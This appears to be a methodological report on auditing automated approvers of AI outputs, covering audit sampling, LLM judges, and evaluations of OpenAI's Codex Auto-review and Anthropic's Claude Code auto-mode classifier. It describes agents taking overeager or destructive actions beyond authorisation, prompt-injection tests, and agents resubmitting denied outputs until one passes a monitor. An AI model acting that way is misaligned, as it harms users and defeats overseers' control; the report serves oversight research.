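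Checking only the outputs a predictor rejects can make it look more accurate than it is. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied 35,618 job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not remote. The model was nearly always right when it called a job remote, so the usual check, reading a sample of the flagged postings, would have made it look highly accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. An approval predictor flags outputs by rejecting them, so it could be right about every rejection and still accept most of the bad outputs.

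### Drawing and reading the sample

The auditor takes a random sample of the outputs the predictor accepted in a given period. Reviewers judge the sample by the same written standard as in the original validation, and the share they reject is an estimate of the share of false approvals among all outputs accepted in that period.

In the running example of 1,000 outputs, predictor X accepts 940, of which 60 (6.4%) are bad. Predictor Y accepts 840, of which 10 (1.2%) are bad. Both agree with the panel 92% of the time, but the share of bad outputs among those accepted is more than five times as high for X as for Y.

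A small audit might not reveal this. Reading 100 accepted outputs from each predictor would typically find six bad ones from X and one from Y. The 95% intervals for the share of bad outputs would be 2.8% to 12.5% for X and 0.2% to 5.4% for Y, which overlap. With 500 outputs from each, the typical counts would be 32 and 6, and the intervals would be 4.6% to 8.9% and 0.6% to 2.6%, which do not overlap.

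Reviewers shouldn't know the predictor's verdict. If they see only accepted outputs, they can work out the verdict even if the column showing it has been deleted. The auditor should therefore mix in some rejected outputs and not say which they are.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of how models apply written rules to cases, has a good example of a blind audit. Three reviewers checked 400 pairs of cases, drawn at random from 6,913 accepted pairs. Each reviewer worked without seeing the models' judgments or the other reviewers' answers, and they discussed their disagreements only afterwards.

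Extra information can change what an auditor finds. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes AI auditors that checked the numbers in drafts produced by writing agents and could see the recipes for recomputing each number. A second, blind audit of the contested items contradicted 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. The rate is probably lower for items that weren't in dispute. Farahat found signs of a similar effect in a human reader, whose judgments of which jobs were remote varied about three times as steeply with pay when the salary was visible. He calls that result suggestive but not conclusive.

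Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in the original validation, because bad outputs are rarer among the accepted ones. Suppose the auditors wrongly reject 2% of good outputs and miss 20% of bad ones. They would reject about 2.9% of the outputs that Y accepted. That is more than twice the true share of bad outputs, and two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore check every output the first reviewer rejects and a random sample of those the first reviewer passes.

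The audit should also record how much damage each bad output could do. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) reports fraud as a share of both approved transactions and approved money. One fraudulent payment of $20,000 among 500 small ones hardly affects the first figure but can greatly increase the second.

### How many accepted outputs to read

If a share p of accepted outputs is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains no bad ones is

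(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%. A clean audit of 300 outputs therefore leaves up to 1% bad at 95% confidence. A useful shortcut is that the upper limit after a clean audit is about 3/n. Showing that less than 0.1% are bad takes about 3,000 outputs, and each bad one found raises the number required:

| Bad outputs found | Sample needed to show less than 1% bad | Sample needed to show less than 0.1% bad |
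|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These figures assume that the auditors catch every bad output. If they miss a fifth of them, up to 1.25% of the accepted outputs could still be bad after an audit of 300 finds none.

An audit will often find bad outputs even when the predictor is good. If 0.5% of accepted outputs are bad, well under the 1% limit, a sample of 300 will contain at least one bad output 78% of the time. A team that plans to read exactly 300 outputs will therefore usually have to read more.

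Very low limits on the share of bad outputs quickly become too expensive to verify. At $15 per review, reading 3,000 outputs costs $45,000, as much as 90 false approvals in the running example. A team that accepts 10,000 outputs a year would save the same $45,000 in yearly damage by cutting its share of bad outputs from 1% to 0.1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds the same pattern in safety tests of AI models. In its example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying one unnecessarily. Under the paper's assumptions, the regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm occurs in 1% of cases, about 9,200 if it occurs in 0.1%, and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

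### Reading risky outputs more often

A simple random sample contains few outputs from small groups, even if those groups are the most dangerous. Suppose Y has accepted 8,000 code changes and 400 shell commands. A random sample of 400 outputs would include only about 19 commands. The team instead reads 200 of each and finds 2 bad changes and 12 bad commands.

Together that is 14 bad outputs in 400, or 3.5%, but this figure is far too high because the sample has too many commands. The team has to weight each group by its real size:

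(8,000 × 1% + 400 × 6%) / 8,400 = 1.2%

The extra commands show that this group needs attention, but they make the estimate of the overall share less precise. Its margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of 400. That estimate is most precise when the team samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts, which here means about 357 changes and 43 commands.

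The team can also group outputs by the predictor's stated probability and read more of the doubtful ones. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, because the team uses them only to form the groups and estimates each group's error rate from the human verdicts. Choi and colleagues tested this by estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.6 points when they checked equal numbers from every confidence group and 2.5 when they sampled the groups in proportion to their size. The theoretically best allocation was only slightly better, at 2.4.

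Sampling too few outputs from the group that seems safe is risky. In Farahat's audit, one reading in the largest unflagged group could represent 300 postings. If an auditor sampled approvals that thinly, finding one bad output would add 300 to the estimated number of bad outputs.

The sample must also include some outputs that X rejected, both to hide X's verdicts from the auditor and to show whether X does better than a program that accepts everything. Suppose an auditor reads only what X accepted and finds that 6.4% is bad. If all 60 outputs that X rejected were good, only 6.0% of the whole stream would be bad, and X would be doing worse than that program. In fact 40 of the 60 are bad, but the auditor can't know that without reading some of them.

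### When to stop

An auditor who keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good will pass too many bad predictors. For example, suppose a team reads 299 accepted outputs and passes the predictor if none is bad. Otherwise it reads on to 473 and passes the predictor if at most one is bad, and if that fails too, it reads on to 628 and allows at most two. Each test alone would pass a predictor with 1% bad approvals about 5% of the time. Using all three in turn raises that to about 9%.

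The simplest solution is to fix the sample size in advance. Another is to divide the 5% risk among the planned checks. For a single test repeated over time, Deng assigns check number t a fraction 6 / (π²t²) of the risk. The first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checks there are. With this split, the first check needs about 350 clean outputs instead of 300.

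Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when the auditor stops. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies them to a stream of outputs. As each output arrives, the system decides at random whether to send it to a person, while keeping the average number of reviews within a budget. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) does something similar for a fixed dataset, choosing which labels to check by how much a correction could change the final score. Its method typically needed far fewer audits than other methods with the same guarantee.

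The team also needs a rule for when to stop relying on the predictor. In the running example, human review is worthwhile when more than 3% of a group's approvals are bad, assuming the human makes no mistakes. Finding 15 or more bad outputs in an audit of 300 would be strong evidence that the share is above 3%. X would reach that number in about 86% of audits, and Y almost never would.

The flaw in this rule is that a team that audits very little will never set off the alarm. Deng instead lets automatic approval continue only while recent audits support it, and otherwise sends the cases back to people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI developers' staff. Auditors would test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and if they failed, work on it would stop until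 they had fixed the problem.

Old audits are weaker evidence because the work may have changed since. Deng adds an allowance for this to the upper limit from the audit:

upper limit + (largest plausible rise per week × average age in weeks) ≤ permitted share

Suppose the upper limit is 2.0%, the permitted share is 3% and the team assumes that the share of bad approvals could rise by 0.1 points a week. If the audits are six weeks old on average, the adjusted limit is 2.6%, which is acceptable. If they are twelve weeks old, it is 3.2%, and automatic approval stops. The team has to choose the assumed weekly rise before it sees the results. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because results for the newest outputs haven't arrived, and the existing evidence is compatible with all of them being good or all of them being bad.

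Deng tested the method on three sets of financial transactions with simulated audits. In simulations that assumed no change over time, it automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. Counting audits of automated decisions, people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of transactions. Auditing too little delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while auditing too much used up the time automation was supposed to save.

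### Planting known defects

Random audits are of little use for very rare failures. If one accepted command in 10,000 would destroy data, an audit of 3,000 will probably contain none. The team can instead write 200 destructive commands, make sure that none of them can run, place them among real requests and count how many the predictor accepts. If it accepts 6, its false approval rate on the planted commands is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. This test does not measure how often destructive commands occur in real requests.

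Seeded defects can also measure how careful the human auditors are. If auditors catch 40 of 50 seeded defects and then find that 1% of real approvals are bad, the true share is probably closer to 1.25%.

The method's main weakness is that planted defects may differ from real ones. Someone inventing a dangerous command will probably choose something recognisable, such as deleting a whole database, while the real danger may be a routine clean-up script with one wrong path. The team can compare how often the predictor catches planted and real defects. If it catches 95% of planted defects but only 12 of 20 real ones found by sampling both accepted and rejected outputs, the planted ones are too easy. Cases adapted from past incidents are usually better than invented ones.

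A predictor tuned on planted defects can overfit to them and become less reliable on real ones. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of writing instructions for language models that grade answers. Automatic methods for improving the instructions often overfitted the synthetic data used to develop them, and a simple written rubric was more accurate on real answers that experts had graded. A team should therefore keep the planted defects it uses for testing separate from any it uses for tuning.

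The number of planted defects can also affect the result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AI-written drafts with seeded defects. The prompt gave the share of faulty drafts and the costs of checking and of missing an error. When told that 2% of drafts were faulty, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases, and it checked more as the rate rose. With nine lookups, it found every seeded defect.

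At those costs, skipping the check at 2% was reasonable, since a full check was worthwhile only above 4.5%. But a reviewer who notices that half the items in a test are faulty may look much harder than usual, in which case the test will overstate its usual catch rate. The experiment didn't include people, but human auditors could plausibly react the same way.

### What OpenAI's Auto-review figures measure

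*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reports OpenAI's own evaluation. The coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. A second agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox and approves or denies them. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 at the time, and newer models may do better.

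| Result | Cases tested |
|---|---|
| 99.1% approved | Real requests that users had approved |
| 99.93% approved | All real actions, including those inside the sandbox |
| 90.3% denied | Synthetic cases of overeager actions |
| 99.3% denied | Synthetic cases of three kinds of prompt injection |
| 96.1% caught | Sessions from the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench |

The 99.1% figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks something a user would have allowed. The sample contains only requests that users approved, so a program that approved everything would score 100%, and the figure can't show how often Auto-review accepts something a user would have refused. The reference verdicts also come from routine reviewers, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them.

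The 90.3% is the share of synthetic test cases that Auto-review caught. In these cases, the agent transfers data without permission, weakens security or does something irreversible. Auto-review approved the other 9.7%. The researchers used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. A program that denied everything would score 100% on this test, so neither figure means much without the other.

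A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that contains new instructions for the agent. The 99.3% covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%, although the researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious. For the MonitoringBench figure, a session counts as caught if Auto-review would have denied any of its actions, which is easier than denying every harmful one.

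The share of approved actions that are harmful depends on how many requests are harmful, so none of these figures measures it. Suppose Auto-review's error rates on real requests matched those in the first and third rows. If one request in 100 were harmful, about one approved action in 1,000 would be harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about one approved action in 10,000 would be, and confirming that with a random audit would take 30,000 approvals with no harmful actions among them.

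An audit of approvals would also leave out most of what the agent does. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration of 10,000 actions in internal use, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. A team that wants to know how often its agent does harm should also sample actions that needed no approval.

### Correcting an estimate from many verdicts

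A team may also want to know what share of all its agent's outputs is acceptable. Having people judge 200 random outputs gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 4 points. The predictor can judge 10,000 at little cost, but its estimate will be biased, since Y accepts 84% of outputs when 90% are good. Two methods combine human judgments of a small sample with the predictor's judgments of many more outputs.

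The first uses the predictor's two error rates, which the human sample measures. Let p be the share of all outputs that the predictor accepts, g the share of good outputs it accepts and b the share of bad outputs it rejects. The share of outputs that are really good is then

(p + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

For Y, p is 0.84, g is 0.922 and b is 0.90, so the estimate is 0.74 / 0.822 = 90%. The denominator is Youden's J, and a small J magnifies any error in the measured rates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in p, g and b.

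The second method is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the predictor's overall figure by its average difference from the human verdicts. A tuned version is

human share in the sample + λ × (predictor's share overall − predictor's share in the sample)

Suppose the reviewers accept 88% of the 200 outputs, while Y accepts 82% of the same outputs and 84% of all 10,000. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the full set. In the simplest form, λ is 1 and the estimate is 88 + (84 − 82) = 90%. The best λ for Y here is about 0.54, which gives 89%.

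Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction by error rates. The table gives approximate margins of error for the running example, with 200 human verdicts and 10,000 from the predictor:

| Method | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
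| Correction by the two error rates | ±7.8 | ±4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±3.7 | ±3.1 |

Correcting for the predictor's error rates can be worse than ignoring the predictor. Y. Choi and colleagues found the same problem in real AI judges. They had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a graded model. Even under ideal conditions, the correction needed fewer human verdicts than a simple random audit in only 6 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but the correction would have needed four times as many human verdicts as the audit.

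The first method, which corrects by error rates, has an advantage when the share of bad outputs changes. Suppose the team measured X's errors when 10% of outputs were bad, and the share then rises to 20%. X now accepts 90.2% of outputs. Subtracting the old average difference of 4 points gives an estimate of 86.2% good, but the true figure is 80%. The first method gives 80%, because X's error rates on good and bad outputs haven't changed.

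Those error rates can also change, especially when the outputs come from another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges on answers from two models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. A team comparing two coding agents should therefore measure the predictor's error rates separately for each.

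Neither method reduces the human review needed to estimate the share of false approvals if the predictor's verdict is the only extra information. Every accepted output has the same verdict, so the verdict can't help distinguish the bad ones. A stated probability or a second model's verdict might help.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased statistical method can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half.

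The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With an unlimited number of free judge verdicts, each human verdict is worth as much as

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human verdicts without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the humans no more often than the model produces acceptable outputs. The factor is then at most 2. They assume that the judge agrees with the humans at least half the time and that the human sample is random.

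For an approval predictor, their condition means that the limit applies to any predictor that agrees with the humans no more often than a program that accepts everything. Suppose a predictor rejects all 100 bad outputs in the running example but also rejects 100 good ones. It agrees with the humans 90% of the time, the same as accepting everything, and the factor is only 1.8.

X and Y fall just outside the condition because their agreement is 92%. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. X and Y each make 80 mistakes and the agent makes 100, so their limit is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. Their actual factors are 1.3 for X and 1.8 for Y. With Y, a team that would otherwise need 400 human verdicts still needs about 220.

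In experiments with judges available in 2024, the factor exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The theorem also applies to newer models, but the limit may not hold if judging is much easier than doing the work. For example, a predictor that can run a program's tests may recognise a broken program far more reliably than the coding agent can write a working one.

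### Outputs chosen for a high score

Some systems generate many candidates and keep the one the predictor scores highest. That candidate is usually worse than its score suggests, because candidates score highest partly because they are good and partly because the predictor overrates them.

Suppose each score is the sum of an output's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 of these standard deviations above the mean:

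2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Selection still helps here, since the winner's true quality of 1.8 is much better than the average candidate's, though choosing the best of 100 by true quality would give 2.5. A team that reported the winner's score as its quality would claim twice the real improvement. Scoring the winner again with a second predictor would remove the overstatement only if the two predictors' errors were independent, and different models often make the same errors.

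Retrying has a similar effect on yes-or-no verdicts. Y accepts 10% of bad outputs. If an agent keeps submitting new versions of a bad output and each has that same chance of approval independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Real attempts are rarely independent. Auto-review limits retrying by interrupting the agent's turn after three denials in a row. An audit has to sample the outputs that remain after any selection or retrying, because error rates measured on first attempts will be too low.

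Quality can also fall when selection goes too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder for a smaller model's score, the true score first rose and then fell. This can happen when some outputs score far above their true quality. The normal distribution in the example makes such large errors extremely rare.

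A high validation score doesn't guarantee good results when a model trains on the predictor's scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models with different benchmark scores to train language models. The benchmark helped identify the weakest reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all led to similar results. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model had different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, even the highest-scoring reward models often didn't help.

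*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't produce stronger language models. This accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate while scoring good and bad outputs almost equally, which gives little signal for improving the model in training. If a team starts training its agent on the predictor's scores, it needs a new audit of what the predictor accepts from that agent.

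## Deciding whether the predictor can replace human review

A team that knows a predictor's error rates still has to decide whether they are low enough. There are four common ways to do this: require a fixed level of agreement with people, require the predictor to do about as well as the reviewer it would replace, compare the expected costs of using the predictor and the reviewer, or measure what happens to real work under each. The choice matters because a predictor that meets one standard can fail another.

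### A fixed threshold

Testing companies have long experience with this decision because they have used software to score essays for decades. In 2012, three researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, published a framework that the industry still uses: Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three limits that testing programmes took from it:

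- Agreement between machine and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa or correlation, should be at least 0.70.
- That agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The 0.70 comes from the idea that the machine should account for about half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49).

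The best argument for fixed limits is that a company can publish them before it sees any results and outsiders can check them, which makes it harder for the company to justify accepting a weak scoring engine. Texas applies versions of all three limits to its state school tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine's scoring met the state's criteria on all 24 written questions, based on a random sample of answers that people had also scored. Some of those answers had also helped train the engine, so this was an easier check than one using only answers the engine had not seen.

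TOEFL is a more recent example. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) explains that a scoring engine marks the speaking and writing answers, while human raters provide its training data and oversee the results. Manna et al. (2025), in *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*, compared the engine with pairs of human raters on random samples of 1,914 writing and 1,521 speaking answers:

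| Correlation | Machine with the average of two humans | One human with another |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Speaking | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The comparison slightly favours the machine because the average of two human scores is less noisy than a single score. If the raters' errors are independent, the machine's correlation with one rater would be about 0.83 for writing and 0.88 for speaking. Both are still within 0.10 of the human figure. A human rater steps in when the engine's confidence in a score is low, and raters also regularly review a random sample.

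The main objection to fixed limits is that they ignore the consequences of errors. To apply the limits to the running example, suppose a routine reviewer approves 25 of the 100 bad outputs and rejects 20 of the 900 good ones. The reviewer's kappa with the panel is a proxy for agreement between two humans. With only two verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

| | Limit | Routine reviewer | X | Y |
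|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with the panel | at least 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Loss compared with the reviewer | below 0.10 | – | 0.285 | 0.095 |
| Difference in average verdict, in standard deviations | below 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.179 |

Under these limits, being too strict is as bad as being too lenient. Y approves only 10 bad outputs, compared with the reviewer's 25, but it fails two of the three limits, the last one because it is too strict. X approves 60 bad outputs and narrowly passes that last limit.

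Passing the limits doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the machine agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.86 and gave almost the same average score. But it scored only 0.25 on a measure of how well it predicted the average score that many raters would give, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the mean.

Overall agreement can also hide problems for particular groups. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between average machine and human scores for some demographic groups taking the GRE.

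Agreement is only one of the criteria in the 2012 framework. Williamson and colleagues also want evidence that the engine suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that the results hold across tasks and versions, and that the consequences for different groups are acceptable. They wrote their guidelines for machine scores that complement human ones in high-stakes tests, so a team that removes human reviewers solely because the predictor reaches 0.70 is using the framework well beyond its purpose.

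### Parity with another reviewer

The parity standard compares the predictor with the person who would otherwise do the work. The best argument for this standard is that it is realistic. If two reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.60 with each other, requiring 0.70 from the predictor holds it to a standard that the current process doesn't meet. Non-inferiority tests such as the AltRA-Test apply the parity standard. Omar and colleagues argue that a small loss of agreement can be acceptable, since model verdicts cost far less than human ones.

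*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applies the standard in a setting where later diagnoses show who was right. It compares Google's AI with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, using 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologist. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist, a difference within the study's 5% margin.

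That margin was generous. The first reader raised a false alarm for about 48 in every 1,000 healthy women, so a margin of 5 percentage points would allow the AI to roughly double that number. The AI added only about 9 per 1,000, but a team that reads "non-inferior" in a report should look up the margin and work out how many extra errors it allows.

Parity also depends on which errors the team counts. In the running example, Y agrees with the panel less often than the routine reviewer does (92% of outputs versus 95.5%) but catches more of the bad outputs (90% versus 75%). For a team that mainly fears false approvals, the catch rate is the relevant comparison.

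The most serious weakness of requiring only parity with human reviewers is that poor reviewers are easy to match. If reviewers catch one dangerous command in seven, a predictor can match them while missing the other six.

### Lower expected cost

A cost comparison gives each kind of error its own weight and includes the price of the review. In the running example, a false approval costs $500, a false rejection $20 and a review $15. For 1,000 outputs:

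| | Agreement with the panel | False approvals | False rejections | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reviewer | 95.5% | $12,500 | $400 | $15,000 | $27,900 |
| X | 92% | $30,000 | $400 | $0 | $30,400 |
| Y | 92% | $5,000 | $1,400 | $0 | $6,400 |

X and Y have the same agreement rate, but replacing the reviewer with X would lose $2,500, while using Y would save $21,500. These totals leave out the cost of running and auditing the predictors, which the team should subtract from any saving.

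The best argument for this standard is that it shows which assumptions the decision depends on. Y makes 50 more false rejections than the reviewer, so it would lose its advantage if each false rejection cost more than $450, which could happen if one delayed an urgent repair or denied someone a payment. X makes as many false rejections as the reviewer, so only the price of reviews and the damage from false approvals matter. X becomes the cheaper choice if a false approval costs less than about $430, or if fewer than about 8.6% of outputs are bad.

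If a panel found Y's 10 false approvals by reading 100 bad outputs, Y's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 17% because of sampling error. Even at that rate, its total would be about $10,100, far below the reviewer's.

The main objection is that an average can hide a single very expensive error. Suppose one of Y's ten false approvals costs $25,000 instead of $500, and the reviewer would have caught it. Y's total rises to $30,900, and the reviewer becomes the better choice. A team that has never seen such a failure can't reliably estimate how often it will happen. The organisation's own accounts will also understate the cost if it falls on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks.

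### Better measured outcomes

The last standard is whether less goes wrong when the predictor decides than when people do. Because it measures harm instead of agreement, it can reveal mistakes that the predictor and the reviewers share. But serious harm is often rare, slow to appear and hard to trace to one decision, so researchers sometimes plant known dangers and count how many the predictor and the reviewers each stop.

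Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind on Claude Code, its coding agent, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code used to ask users to approve its actions by default. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead, and it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic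 gives:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

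In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable because plans and commands differ, but they suggest that people will object when a question seems worth reading.

Inattention this severe can make human review worse than none. At the running example's prices, approving everything unread costs $50,000 per 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the bad ones would bring the total to $58,600, because the reviews would cost more than the damage they prevented. Reviewing pays only if the reviewer catches more than about 31%. (Clicking through a prompt costs far less than $15, so the break-even point for commands would be lower.)

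### How far the Claude Code result goes

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about 2 points, but the figure may not hold for developers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and developers may look harder at a command that could destroy their work. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

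Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures the average over many people and can't show whether a few careful reviewers would catch most dangers. An organisation that can choose and train its reviewers should measure them separately.

The commands were "clearly dangerous", which is what the classifier is designed to block, but real cases are often less clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The August experiment doesn't show how often the classifier would block safe commands.

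In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A real user knows what the request meant, but a paid tester in an artificial project may not, so the experiment removed one of the main advantages a real user has over a classifier.

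The comparison also involves a conflict of interest, because the company that sells the product designed it. In an independent test that focused on ambiguous cases, the classifier missed far more.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is closer to a real outcome, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

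The experiment is good evidence that a classifier catches more obvious dangers than people who click through dozens of prompts, but weak evidence about careful review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial gives better evidence about outcomes because its two groups are alike at the start. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports such a trial, called MASAI, with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). It also gave the radiologists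 decision support.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. A higher detection rate can be misleading if the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, including those that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial aimed to show that AI support was no worse.

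The drop in missed cancers did not bring many more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

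The trial strongly supports replacing some of the second readings, but not removing radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also tested only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. In MASAI, that score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so an update can change which ones get a second reading as well as the software's accuracy.

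Most software teams could run a smaller version of this trial. They could randomly assign half of the low-risk code changes to a person and half to the predictor, then count the bugs, reversals and complaints that follow. They would have to treat both groups of changes alike afterwards, since a team that watched the predictor's changes more closely would find more bugs in them.

### Whether a human and a model together do better

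A team that distrusts both the predictor and the reviewer may want to use both. How much this helps depends on what each catches that the other misses. In the Claude Code experiment, blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers also helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. Some dangers were apparently harder for both to detect.

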